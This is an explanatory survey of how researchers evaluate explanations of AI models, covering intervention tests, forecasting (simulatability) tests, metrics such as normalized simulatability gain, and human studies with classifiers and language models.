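# Judging explanations of AI models by how well they forecast behaviour on new inputs

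## What do the two tests of an explanation ask?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives its outputs. People need explanations because a neural network turns an input into an output through arithmetic on learned numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell why it gave an output by reading those numbers. Lenders, hospitals and courts still use machine-learning models, and some places legally require reasons for decisions. A US lender that rejects a loan application must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

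Researchers test explanations of a model, called the *target model*, in two main ways. In an *intervention test*, they change the cause given in the explanation for an output and check whether the output changes as expected. In a *forecasting test*, they give the explanation to a person or another model, called the *predictor*, and measure how much it helps the predictor forecast the target model's outputs on inputs the explanation wasn't written for. Some papers call the predictor a simulator, a judge or an observer.

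### What counts as an explanation

Many methods highlight features of the input, such as words in a review or fields in an application form. LIME, one of the best known, makes many altered copies of an input, records the target model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving each selected feature a weight. Anchor searches for a short rule under which the target model nearly always gives the same output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested both methods on people, along with a method that explains an output by pointing to the most similar known case.

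Written explanations came with language models. A *self-explanation* is a reason the target model writes for its own answer, and a *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Written reasons can include more than highlighting can. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) note in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a written reason can mention background knowledge that the model used but that appears nowhere in the input. Researchers who study the insides of networks instead explain a model by describing its parts. They might propose that a certain neuron, or a certain pattern across many neurons, stands for Texas and contributes to the answer.

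A reader may find any of these convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Later papers keep citing this distinction. It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written will learn to produce reasons people like, with nothing tying them to the target model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

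Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as proof that it is faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words whenever the target model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users accept the model's answer when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human ratings of explanation quality from any measurement of faithfulness, because people able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

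Faithfulness in their sense comes in degrees. Because an explanation simplifies, it will not match the model on every input, so it is useful to know how faithful it is for a given task or region of inputs. But "reasoning process" has no agreed definition, and nobody can measure a match to it directly, so each test measures something narrower. An intervention test measures *interventional faithfulness*, which is whether changing what the explanation names changes the output in the way the explanation implies. A forecasting test measures *predictive validity*, which is whether the explanation supports correct predictions on new inputs, including inputs that differ systematically from those the explanation was based on (a *distribution shift*). Researchers disagree about whether either property implies the other.

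### Intervention tests

A tester can change the input, the reasoning text that the model writes, or the model's internal state.

Erasure is the simplest way to change the input. The tester can delete the features that the explanation marks as important and expect the output to change, which tests *comprehensiveness*, or delete everything else and expect the output to stay the same, which tests *sufficiency*. The two tests can disagree. For example, a film review might contain both "dreadful" and "tedious", with an explanation that highlights only "dreadful". If that word alone is enough for a negative verdict, the explanation does well on sufficiency. But if "tedious" still produces a negative verdict after "dreadful" is deleted, the explanation does badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third common one, can rank the same pair of explanations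 in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation is for.

Testers can also add to the input. Siegel and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, a sentence about people riding in a carriage behind four horses, and asked whether it supports, contradicts or leaves open the hypothesis that the horses are scrawny. Then they inserted "joyous" before "horses". The model's probabilities over the three verdicts shifted by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its new explanation was that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. This counts in the explanation's favour because it mentioned a word that affected the verdict. A model could pass this test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, so Siegel and colleagues score whether explanations mention influential words more often than words without influence.

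A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so testers can edit the chain and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, planted mistakes in them, paraphrased them and replaced them with dots. Cutting the chain short changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems.

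In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) alter one step in the written chain, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there. This keeps the model from solving the problem again from the question, as it could if asked for the answer in a fresh turn. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, followed the planted error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on grade-school maths and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the maths problems got numerical errors and the reasoning tasks got verbal ones. But when Jia and Mu also planted numerical errors in the hard set's arithmetic problems, the figure was 64.5 per cent, so the difference seems to come from difficulty. When the figure is low, the answer depends little on the written chain. A high figure shows that the answer does depend on the text, but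 Jia and Mu note that the text still may or may not reflect the computation inside the network.

Researchers test explanations of a model's internal parts by changing those parts while the model runs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take their standard from an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin, and an internal feature associated with Texas becomes active in the process. At this stage, it is only a hypothesis that the model uses the feature to reach its answer. To test it, the experimenters suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered Sacramento. If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the model should still have answered Austin. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belong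 to a more readable replacement network that researchers trained to imitate the original, although the effect appears in the original's own output.

In an *interchange intervention*, the tester runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state, and substitutes the copy for the corresponding part while the network processes another input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents this as a key method of causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a simple causal model matches the workings of a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal theory. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the causal model and the network give the same output. At 100 per cent, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network.

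### Forecasting tests

The forecasting test grew out of an older requirement for models themselves. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model *simulatable* in the strictest sense if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This depends more on a model's size than its type. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. No one could work through a modern language model this way. Researchers now use the word more loosely, to describe how accurately a predictor can forecast the target model's output, and they ask how much an explanation improves that accuracy.

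Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two versions of the test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In *forward simulation*, the predictor gets an input and an explanation and has to say what the target model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the predictor gets an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what must change in the input to make the model give a different output.

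Hase and Bansal changed both tests. An explanation of an input can reveal the model's output for that input, so in their forward test people first study explained examples and then predict the outputs for different inputs. Open-ended suggestions for edits are hard to collect in large numbers, so in their counterfactual test people see an edited input and predict the output. Studies of language models have tended to use this version of the counterfactual test. The edited input is called a *counterfactual input*, a term that also covers closely related inputs, such as a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects.

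*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a simple version of the procedure. The predictor sees a question, the target model's answer and a second question about the same material, then predicts the model's answer to the second question. It predicts again after also seeing the explanation of the first answer. The scoring formulas start from the difference in accuracy between predictions made with and without the explanation.

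In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues give an example of what such a test can catch. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. Anyone reading this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would answer a related question.

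In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps a reader predict what the model will do with similar cases. Suppose a language model finds heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. Age then made the difference, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention it. How much an explanation helps also depends on who is using it. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's complete list of weights is perfectly faithful but tells a human reader next to nothing, while a computer can use the same list to reproduce the model's outputs.

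Language models complicate both tests because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. An answer that changes after an edit might have changed without the edit, and a predictor can be wrong about one run but right about most.

### An invented loan model

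The two tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A lender's model approves every applicant with an income of at least $40,000 and rejects the rest. Of 100 applicants, 50 have that income. Homeowners make up 48 of those 50 and 2 of the other 50. Someone who guesses without knowing anything about the model will get about 50 of the 100 decisions right.

| Explanation | Correct forecasts, these 100 applicants | Correct forecasts per 100 where ownership is unrelated to income | Effect of changing only what the explanation names |
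|---|---|---|---|
| "It looks at income, and approves from 40,000 dollars up" | 100 | 100 | Decision flips when income crosses 40,000 |
| "It looks at home ownership, and approves owners" | 96 | about 50 | None |
| "Unit 12 carries income to the output" | about 50, by guessing | about 50, by guessing | Decision flips |

The explanation about home ownership is false, but it correctly forecasts 96 of 100 decisions, those for the 48 owners with enough income and the 48 non-owners without it. Only its errors on the other four applicants show that it is false. In a town where ownership is unrelated to income and half the applicants still reach the threshold, it would be right about half the time, whatever share of people there own homes. An intervention shows directly that the explanation is false, because changing the ownership field while holding an applicant's income fixed does not change the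 decision.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the same problem inside a network. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and inputs like the training data cannot show which. Only the first would mean that the model assigns gender by profession, which may be a bias someone needs to fix. Distinguishing the two requires inputs where one appears without the other, so Lee and colleagues want claims about a network's insides to come with predictions for such inputs.

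The statement about unit 12 has the opposite weakness. Suppose the network does hold income in that unit. A tester copies the unit's value from an approved applicant's run into a rejected applicant's run, and the rejection turns into an approval, so the statement passes this test. But it gives no income threshold, so a predictor who has only this statement cannot tell whether an applicant who earns 38,000 dollars will be approved. With a few dozen past decisions as well, the same predictor could probably work out the threshold, so a poor forecasting result depends partly on what else the predictor sees.

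American loan notices leave a similar gap. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, yet one purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short so they can improve. A notice that cites insufficient income may be accurate and still leave the applicant unsure how much more income would be enough.

### Why people want forecasts

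Both the applicant and anyone deciding when to rely on the model want to know what it will do next time. Lipton suggests that trust in a model may involve knowing for which examples it is right, as well as how often. Handing work over to a model that errs only where people also err isn't expected to make results worse, but if the model errs on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) note that a forecast about a single input can be used to decide whether the system should abstain, flag its answer or pass the case to a human reviewer.

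Lipton also retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, because the asthma patients in its data had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who knew that the model predicted lower risk for asthmatics could forecast, before any patient came to harm, that a hospital using the model to set priorities would give them less care.

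## How is a forecasting test built and scored?

Testers usually run a forecasting test on hundreds or thousands of pairs of inputs. In the heart disease cases that Mayne and colleagues used, each pair goes through these steps:

1. The target model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The tester chooses a second patient who resembles the first.
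3. The predictor reads both descriptions and the target model's answer for the first patient, then forecasts its answer for the second. It makes another forecast after also reading the explanation.
4. The target model answers for the second patient, and the tester checks both forecasts against that answer.

A predictor that knows the subject may answer the question itself instead of forecasting the target model's answer, so testers state the task explicitly. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts the predictor to forecast the target model's behaviour, regardless of the correct answer, and to apply the decision process that the target model's reasoning relied on. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave human participants a similar instruction and called the target model a "robot".

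Most recent tests use language models as predictors because people are slow and expensive. It isn't clear how well the models stand in for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions matched those of human predictors about as well as the humans' matched each other's (0.49 against 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But in Hong and Roth's study, the predictor model's yes/no forecasts matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues average over five predictor models so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

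### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues score explanations with two measures. *Simulation precision* is how often a reader's forecasts from the explanation turn out to be right:

precision = forecasts that match the target model's output ÷ inputs for which the reader could make a forecast

The reader can decline to forecast. Suppose a model answers that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores should expect it to answer that pigs can too. If the explanation were only that omnivores can eat meat, the reader would have no basis for a forecast about pigs and chopsticks. Chen and colleagues call such an input *unsimulatable* and leave it out of the score. If a reader can forecast the model's answers for six of ten inputs and gets five right, precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent.

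*Simulation generality* is how varied those usable inputs are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two different usable inputs

"Humans do not consume meat" supports forecasts about a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it should score higher on generality. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences by their overlapping phrases, their shared words, and the closeness of the numerical representations a language model gives them. One set of test questions got generality scores of 73, 66 and 30 out of 100 with these three measures, so scores are comparable only if they use the same measure.

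Neither precision nor generality measures how many forecasts an explanation supports. An explanation that lets readers forecast the model's behaviour on only two of ten inputs can still have perfect precision, and high generality if those two inputs are very different. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a forecast for every pair.

### Gain over a baseline

More seriously, precision doesn't show what the explanation contributed, because Chen and colleagues had no condition in which readers forecast without one. They did check that precision could detect very bad explanations. When they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. But an explanation of the rejected answer also includes that answer, which could mislead readers even without the reasoning.

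Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already pointed out that a predictor may be able to guess the output from the input alone. They subtracted the predictor's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. (They also corrected for explanations that give the answer away, a problem that arises most directly when the predictor forecasts the same output that the explanation is about.) The difference is the *simulatability gain*:

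gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Say a tester has 200 pairs, and the predictor gets 140 right without explanations and 155 right with them. Accuracy rises from 70 to 77.5 per cent, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 77.5 per cent might greatly overestimate how much the explanations helped.

The gain is also a net figure. The explanations might have corrected 15 forecasts and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 25. The difference matters to someone relying on the explanations, so both counts are worth reporting.

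The gain also depends on what the predictor sees in the baseline condition. Hase and colleagues gave it only the input, while Mayne and colleagues also showed it the target model's answer to the original question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly compares a predictor that sees the reasoning with one that sees only the outcome.

Mayne and colleagues tried removing the original question and answer from the baseline, so that the predictor started with only the new question. Among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the smallest then showed the largest gain, although it had the lowest score under the usual baseline. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so seeing one of its answers was very informative, regardless of its explanation. Including the answer in the baseline keeps the explanation from getting credit for this.

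### Normalized gain

A gain of 7.5 points is more impressive if only 10 points were available than if 50 were. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, the predictor got 60 forecasts wrong without explanations, and the explanations reduced that number by 15. NSG is therefore 15/60, or 25 per cent. An NSG of 100 per cent means the explanations led to perfect forecasts, and a negative NSG means they made the forecasts worse.

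NSG becomes unstable when the baseline is high, because it then depends on very few errors. If the predictor had got 190 of the 200 right without explanations, two more correct forecasts would correct 2 of the 10 remaining errors and raise NSG by 20 points, compared with about 3 points in the original example. If explanations caused a net loss of 20 correct forecasts, NSG would be −200 per cent from a baseline of 190, compared with −33 per cent from a baseline of 140. One such figure could dominate an average of NSG over several small tests. Mayne and colleagues average the predictors' accuracies before calculating NSG, which reduces this risk.

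Normalizing doesn't make scores from different predictors comparable, though. Here are the weakest and strongest of the five that Mayne and colleagues used, with NSG worked out from the accuracies they report:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% |

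The stronger predictor makes better forecasts in both conditions but gains less from the explanations, perhaps because it can already work out some of what they contain. An NSG therefore depends on the predictor or group of predictors used, and it could fall as predictors improve even if the explanations stay the same. Rankings seem steadier than scores. The five predictors largely agreed on which target models had the most helpful explanations, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

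### Choosing the test inputs

The choice of test inputs may matter as much as the choice of predictor. Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and tried seven kinds of follow-up question. Language models wrote some, and others followed set recipes, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 percentage points on one kind and lowered it by 2 on another, but with 100 forecasts per kind, differences of this size could be due to chance. Baseline accuracy varied far more, from 36 to 82 per cent, so some kinds of question left much more room for improvement than others.

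Mayne and colleagues describe three ways to choose test inputs badly, one of which is to change too little. Many tests alter a single word or concept at a time, which can miss the way a model combines features. For example, a loan model might approve anyone who has either a high income or a house. If an applicant has both, lowering the income alone or removing the house alone leaves the decision unchanged, so an explanation that mentioned neither would pass both checks. The test would reveal the omission only if it changed both at once.

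Another mistake is to create inputs that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. It also produced an executive on less than $3,000 a month, a combination that doesn't occur in the data. A target model's response to an impossible patient may be weak evidence of how it responds to real ones, and we can hardly expect an explanation to cover the case.

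The third mistake is to choose inputs so distant that the predictor needs information the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues take their example from the instructions Chen and colleagues gave language models for writing test questions. A model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but the predictor also needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. If the model has that weight wrong, the forecast will probably fail even though the explanation described the model's reasoning accurately.

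A model that thinks pigs aren't omnivores could say that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its claim that omnivores can. Chen and colleagues decided that readers should fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes about every test input would take too long. That's a reasonable practical choice, and arguably a fair one if the aim is to find out whether explanations mislead ordinary users. But a low score can then come from a model's odd beliefs about the world as well as from a false account of its reasoning.

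### Written inputs and real data

Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the test inputs. Each model was given the original question, the answer and the explanation, and had to write a new question for which it could confidently guess the target model's answer. This method works on almost any subject and focuses the test on the explanation's content. However, readers could make a forecast for only 59 per cent of the resulting factual questions. The figure was nearly as high, at 56 per cent, for an older program that edited questions without using the explanations, but its questions were much less varied.

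A drawback of this approach is that each explanation influences the questions used to test it. A narrow explanation tends to lead to narrow questions, which may never test a cause it leaves out. If a loan model's explanation mentions only income, a question writer working from it has little reason to vary home ownership.

Mayne and colleagues instead took most of their test inputs from existing tables of data, such as medical records and census returns. They grouped numbers like age into bands, then looked for pairs of rows that differed in at most two features. They required each group of similar rows to contain a mix of outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease. A template turned each row into a short description. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. One dataset, a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, had no fixed table of features, so they generated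 its scenarios with a program.

Using existing rows largely avoids impossible patients, allows two features to change together, and keeps the explanation from influencing the choice of inputs. It doesn't guarantee that every row describes a real person, since the employee dataset is synthetic. A bigger restriction is that the method needs a table with a manageable number of features, which most uses of language models don't have. For a set of questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues went back to having a language model write the inputs, but also instructed it to keep them possible.

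*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also takes its inputs from an existing collection, in this case questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. Each of its 1,204 test pairs consists of two randomly chosen questions about the same passage. The questions are natural, but the pairing doesn't control how closely they're related, so the explanation of one answer may be irrelevant to the other.

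The distance between the test inputs and the originals affects the score even when every input is sensible. With Qwen3-32B as the target model, Mayne and colleagues let the rows differ in up to one, three or five features, and NSG fell as the distance grew. They expected this, because an explanation of one decision is most informative about similar cases. Reports of an NSG should therefore include this distance.

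### The ceiling set by randomness

A target model whose answers vary from run to run limits how accurate any predictor can be. If the model answers "yes" to an input 80 per cent of the time, the best forecast is "yes", which will be wrong in one run out of five.

To find out how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues ran two target models repeatedly on all the test inputs. They then calculated the score of an imaginary predictor that always forecasts each model's most common answer to each input.

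| Target model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG | Share of the possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The last column divides the measured score by the ceiling. The measured scores suggest that the two models are explained almost equally well, but Qwen3-32B does somewhat better once the scores are adjusted for consistency. Both models had baselines of about 71 per cent, so a ceiling of 77.8 per cent NSG corresponds to about 94 per cent accuracy. Randomness that makes answers inconsistent in roughly 6 per cent of cases is therefore enough to make more than a fifth of the NSG scale unattainable.

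Mayne and colleagues conclude that randomness doesn't account for most of the shortfall. This seems right, but false explanations don't account for all of the rest, because the imaginary predictor knows the usual answer to every test input, far more than a paragraph about one patient could convey. They also note that a perfectly faithful model would mention in its explanation that it was uncertain, but they never saw a model do this. Doing so would add little to the NSG score anyway, since the predictor has to commit to one answer.

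### Testing explanations of free text

All these scores depend on being able to match a forecast to the output, which is easy for yes/no answers and still manageable for short phrases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* scores forecasts of short answers by both exact match and word overlap. If the target model's answer is "Office of Western Medicine" and the forecast is "Western Medicine", the forecast fails on exact match but scores 0.67 on word overlap.

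Nobody can forecast the exact wording of longer text, such as a news summary, however good the explanation is. Chen and colleagues suggested showing the predictor the real output among several fakes and asking which one the model wrote. The fakes would need careful design. For instance, if the explanation is that the model tends to mention named people and places, the fakes should leave them out.

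*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether the output contains what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony, even without knowing the exact wording.

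Their method splits each explanation into small pieces of information. A new document is usable if it contains something corresponding to every piece, such as a key event or a quotation. Precision is the share of the pieces that appear in the model's output for that document. If an explanation mentions a key event, a quotation and a statistic, and the new summary includes only the event and the statistic, precision is 2/3. Generality is again one minus the average similarity of the usable documents.

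Medical advice needs an extra step because the details in a patient's question differ from the recommendations in the answer. Limpijankit and colleagues sort the pieces into patient information, which must appear in the new question, and suggestions, which should appear in the new answer.

One study tested GPT-4 Turbo on news articles and on questions from a Taiwanese health website. The model wrote the outputs and explanations, split the explanations into pieces and produced three new inputs for each one. Human annotators then checked which pieces appeared where.

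| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before writing | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After writing | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before writing | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After writing | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automated test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 gave similar results, with precision between 0.66 and 0.93 for summaries and between 0.46 and 0.66 for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as picking out the main points of an article, than on those that depend on stored knowledge.

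Much of the difference may come from the test, however. GPT-4 Turbo split 96 per cent of the summary explanations correctly, but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a possible cause. Of its new articles, 74 of 76 were usable, compared with 52 of 90 new medical questions. Limpijankit and colleagues checked that precision reached 1.00 when the model could see the original explanation as it wrote its output, and they infer that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour. But an output that follows an explanation closely would probably repeat any wrongly extracted pieces, so this check could miss the effect of splitting errors. The researchers accept that the method suits medical advice less well.

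New details can also change medical advice for good reason. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who is told to warm up and take it easier. If the person adds that they've started a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. The new question still contains everything in the original explanation, so it counts as usable, and the explanation loses points because the advice changed.

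The summary scores are also hard to interpret, because there was no condition without explanations and most readers would expect a news summary to mention the key event anyway. The prompt included an instruction to keep explanations abstract and a threat of a heavy penalty for specific ones, which must have made the explanations more general.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoid the problem of wording by asking the predictor about one feature of the output. In one case, Gemma 3 27B describes a short random-number program and says its results run from 2 to 9, when they actually run from 2 to 11. The predictor estimates the probability that renaming the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change how often the model makes this mistake by at least 30 percentage points. The tester then samples 30 responses to each version of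 the prompt. In this case, the mistake appeared in 26 responses with the original names and 1 with the new names.

This method works for any behaviour that a yes/no question can pick out, however long the response. Measuring rates also reduces much of the randomness that comes from relying on a single run. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim of this kind as true only if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as false only if it moved by at most 15, which excludes borderline cases. Unlike Mayne and colleagues, they discard edits that change several things at once, because they want to know whether a particular feature drives the behaviour. That makes the results easier to interpret but leaves combinations of features untested.

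An explanation's score is how much it improves on forecasts made from the prompt and response alone. The highest possible score is unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

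## Have explanations helped people predict classifiers?

Researchers used people as predictors before they used language models. In most of the early experiments, people forecast the outputs of *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Explanations sometimes helped, but most comparisons showed no clear gain. Researchers still run such studies, although some, such as Hong and Roth, now ask people to forecast the behaviour of language models instead.

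### Learning from feedback

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict a model that answers questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Some participants forecast which answer the model would give, and others forecast whether it would be right. Each participant saw 100 images with the same question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 for practice and 50 for the test. The 280 participants made 28,000 forecasts in total.

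Participants who got feedback after each practice forecast predicted the model's exact answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who didn't. Feedback also raised accuracy from 63 to about 76 per cent when participants forecast whether the model would be right. Participants had learned the model's habits, such as usually saying that it wasn't raining, whatever the picture showed.

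Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation, and none made a statistically significant difference to how well people predicted the model's behaviour, with or without feedback. The explanations were a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the words and image regions the model gave most weight to, and a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind an answer. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

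### Five methods compared

People learn a lot from examples alone, so a fair test has to measure what explanations add to them. Hase and Bansal ran such a test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test with different material, and the researchers collected 2,166 forecasts in all. One target model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

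In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then forecast its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and forecast the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they forecast the outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original outputs. Hase and Bansal chose the original inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant participants couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

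Hase and Bansal tested two methods besides LIME, Anchor and the prototype method, which points to the most similar known case. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the output, and the composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns of results group the forecasts by type of data, and the last two group the same forecasts by type of test.

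| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on income records and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. But with 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, we should expect about one false positive even if no method works. The prototype result also applies only to a network designed to classify inputs by comparing them with stored cases, so it doesn't show that prototypes would explain an ordinary network.

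Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. These ratings didn't predict whether the explanation helped. The composite explanations of income records, for example, averaged 5.1, the second-highest rating for that data, but improved accuracy by 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal estimated how much more often participants forecast correctly when they rated an explanation 5 instead of 4. For film reviews, the difference was somewhere between a 2.9-point decrease and a 5.2-point increase, and the range for income records was almost the same. A weak relationship is still possible, but asking people to rate an explanation seems a poor way to find out whether it will help them forecast.

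### Letting people experiment

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to use it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this by giving people a test example after every two training examples. They also let participants edit the inputs and watch the model's output and confidence change as they typed. During training, participants could see the explanation change too. The 173 participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to about 225 texts.

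The target models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60 per cent accurate at this themselves, so participants had little prior knowledge to rely on. One model was linear, which means it gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The other was BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had adapted to the task. Participants first guessed the model's output for a review, then tried to flip that output by editing the text without changing the experience it described.

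For BERT, the researchers tried LIME and integrated gradients, which both score each word's influence. They also trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT and highlighted words according to the student's weights. One group also received a list of the 20 strongest words for each verdict.

| Target model | Explanation during training | Correct forecasts | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
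| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Student's word weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the forecasts. This is most surprising for the linear model, because its word weights are a true and almost complete account of how it works. But the scores include guesses from the training phase, some made before people had seen many explanations, which could hide some learning.

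The word lists did help people flip BERT's verdicts, even though participants could no longer see the lists during the test. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and verdicts without understanding how all the words in a review combine. Someone who knows one word strongly associated with "genuine" can add it and check whether the verdict changes, but to forecast a verdict they have to weigh that word against all the others.

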